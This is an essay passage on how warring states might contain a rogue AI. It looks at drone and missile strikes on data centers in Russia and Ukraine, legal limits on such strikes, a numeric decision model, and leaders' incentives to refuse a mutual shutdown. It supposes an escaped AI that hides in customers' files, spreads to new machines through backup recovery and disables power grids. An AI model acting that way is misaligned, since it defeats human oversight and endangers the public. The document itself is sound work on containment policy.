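Yandex had rehearsed losing only one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three within four days, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. Russians had trouble with email, taxis, food deliveries and payments. A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center, because the servers depend on power and cooling equipment that is expensive to replace. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) reports that Datagroup could not restore its data center after a ballistic missile hit it.

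A state could therefore shut down some of its enemy's known data centers by force and keep them down for months, but this would be a bad way to contain an AI. After the strikes, Yandex arranged for customers to move their data and services to three competing Russian cloud companies. Most of the AWS customers recovered in other regions by restoring backups or copying data. If a rogue AI had been hiding among those customers' files, the recovery could have carried it to new machines. The attacker would also have destroyed logs that might have shown where else it had gone.

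Some of the enemy's data may also be outside its territory. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. An attacker could therefore reach more of Russia's computing than of Ukraine's, though Russia's policy would also make an orderly shutdown easier.

Ukraine presented its strikes on Russian data centers as retaliation. President Volodymyr Zelensky confirmed them by saying, "We always respond in kind," Antoniuk reports. Such attacks would make a later containment agreement harder, because a list of data centers to inspect would look even more like a list of targets, and an operator who had lost one building to a drone would want to hide the next.

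The law might not allow a strike to stop an AI. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in international humanitarian law, told the Armenian site Mitk (2026) that a data center is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Storing military intelligence or running military AI could meet the first condition. A commercial data center that held an escaped AI alongside hospital records might not, particularly if the attacker believed the AI did not belong to the enemy. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thinks the strikes on Russian data centers probably broke humanitarian law.

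The model also gives little support for strikes as a substitute for cooperation. Suppose a government shuts down its own computers and destroys half of the enemy's, and this raises the chance of containment from 0.1 to 0.2. With q at 0.3, the benefit is 30, which is less than the 50 it loses by shutting down its own computers. If it could destroy every computer that mattered and raise the chance to 0.6, the benefit would be 150, or 100 after subtracting the loss from the shutdown, and the harm from retaliation would still have to be subtracted. No attacker in 2026 came close to that level of destruction. A government might still bomb the data centers for ordinary military reasons and say that it was fighting the AI.

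### Self-preservation or a gamble

The best reason to expect leaders to comply is that a rogue AI could kill them too. In the model, the loss from a rogue AI (L) is 1,000, only 20 times the loss from shutting down. That may be far too low if the danger is human extinction. With L at 100,000, a mutual shutdown could hold once q reached 0.18%. A government that put the threat at 5% should then shut down even if it saw only a 5% chance that its enemy would join in.

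As the AI spread, a state would also lose less by switching off its computers. An army cannot safely use a logistics system that might be sending ammunition to the wrong place, so it loses less by turning that system off. Governments have already accepted heavy losses from shutdowns. Iran stayed almost entirely offline for nearly three months of 2026, and Russia keeps switching off mobile data to try to stop drones. However, both governments controlled how long their shutdowns lasted and could exempt the services they needed most.

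A clear threat would help. Sarah Kreps, the first author in the RAND volume, argues that uncertainty about AI is more dangerous than its capabilities, and that a shared understanding of the risks could make states behave more predictably. Two governments watching the same AI disable their power grids might agree about it faster than they could by exchanging evidence. By then, though, p₂ might be much lower than when the first government became suspicious.

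Leaders at war sometimes accept terrible risks to avoid defeat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and think similar reasoning could lead officials in an AI race to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI. They contrast this with Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, who set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Their warning is about building dangerous AI, but an official who would take such a risk to build a system might also take it to keep one running.

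A leader who expects to lose power or be killed if his country is defeated has little to lose personally by taking a risk that is bad for the country. Political scientists call taking such a risk "gambling for resurrection". Germany's leaders took a comparable gamble in 1917, when they resumed unrestricted submarine warfare even though they expected it to bring the United States into the war.

In the model, with q at 0.3, a mutual shutdown reduces the chance of an AI disaster by 15 percentage points (0.3 × 0.5). Suppose such a leader thinks that either an AI disaster or defeat would kill him. He is then safer refusing the shutdown if it would raise his chance of defeat by more than about 15 points. The population might survive a defeat, so it would want him to accept the shutdown.

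Leaders who are winning, or who could survive a defeat, are more likely to agree to a full shutdown than leaders who are close to losing everything. The latter might still give up commercial data centers that matter little to the war, but they are much less likely to switch off the computers that keep their armies in the field in exchange for an enemy's promise to do the same. An offer to leave them in power, or to suspend the enemy's offensive while the computers were off, might persuade them more than further evidence about the AI.
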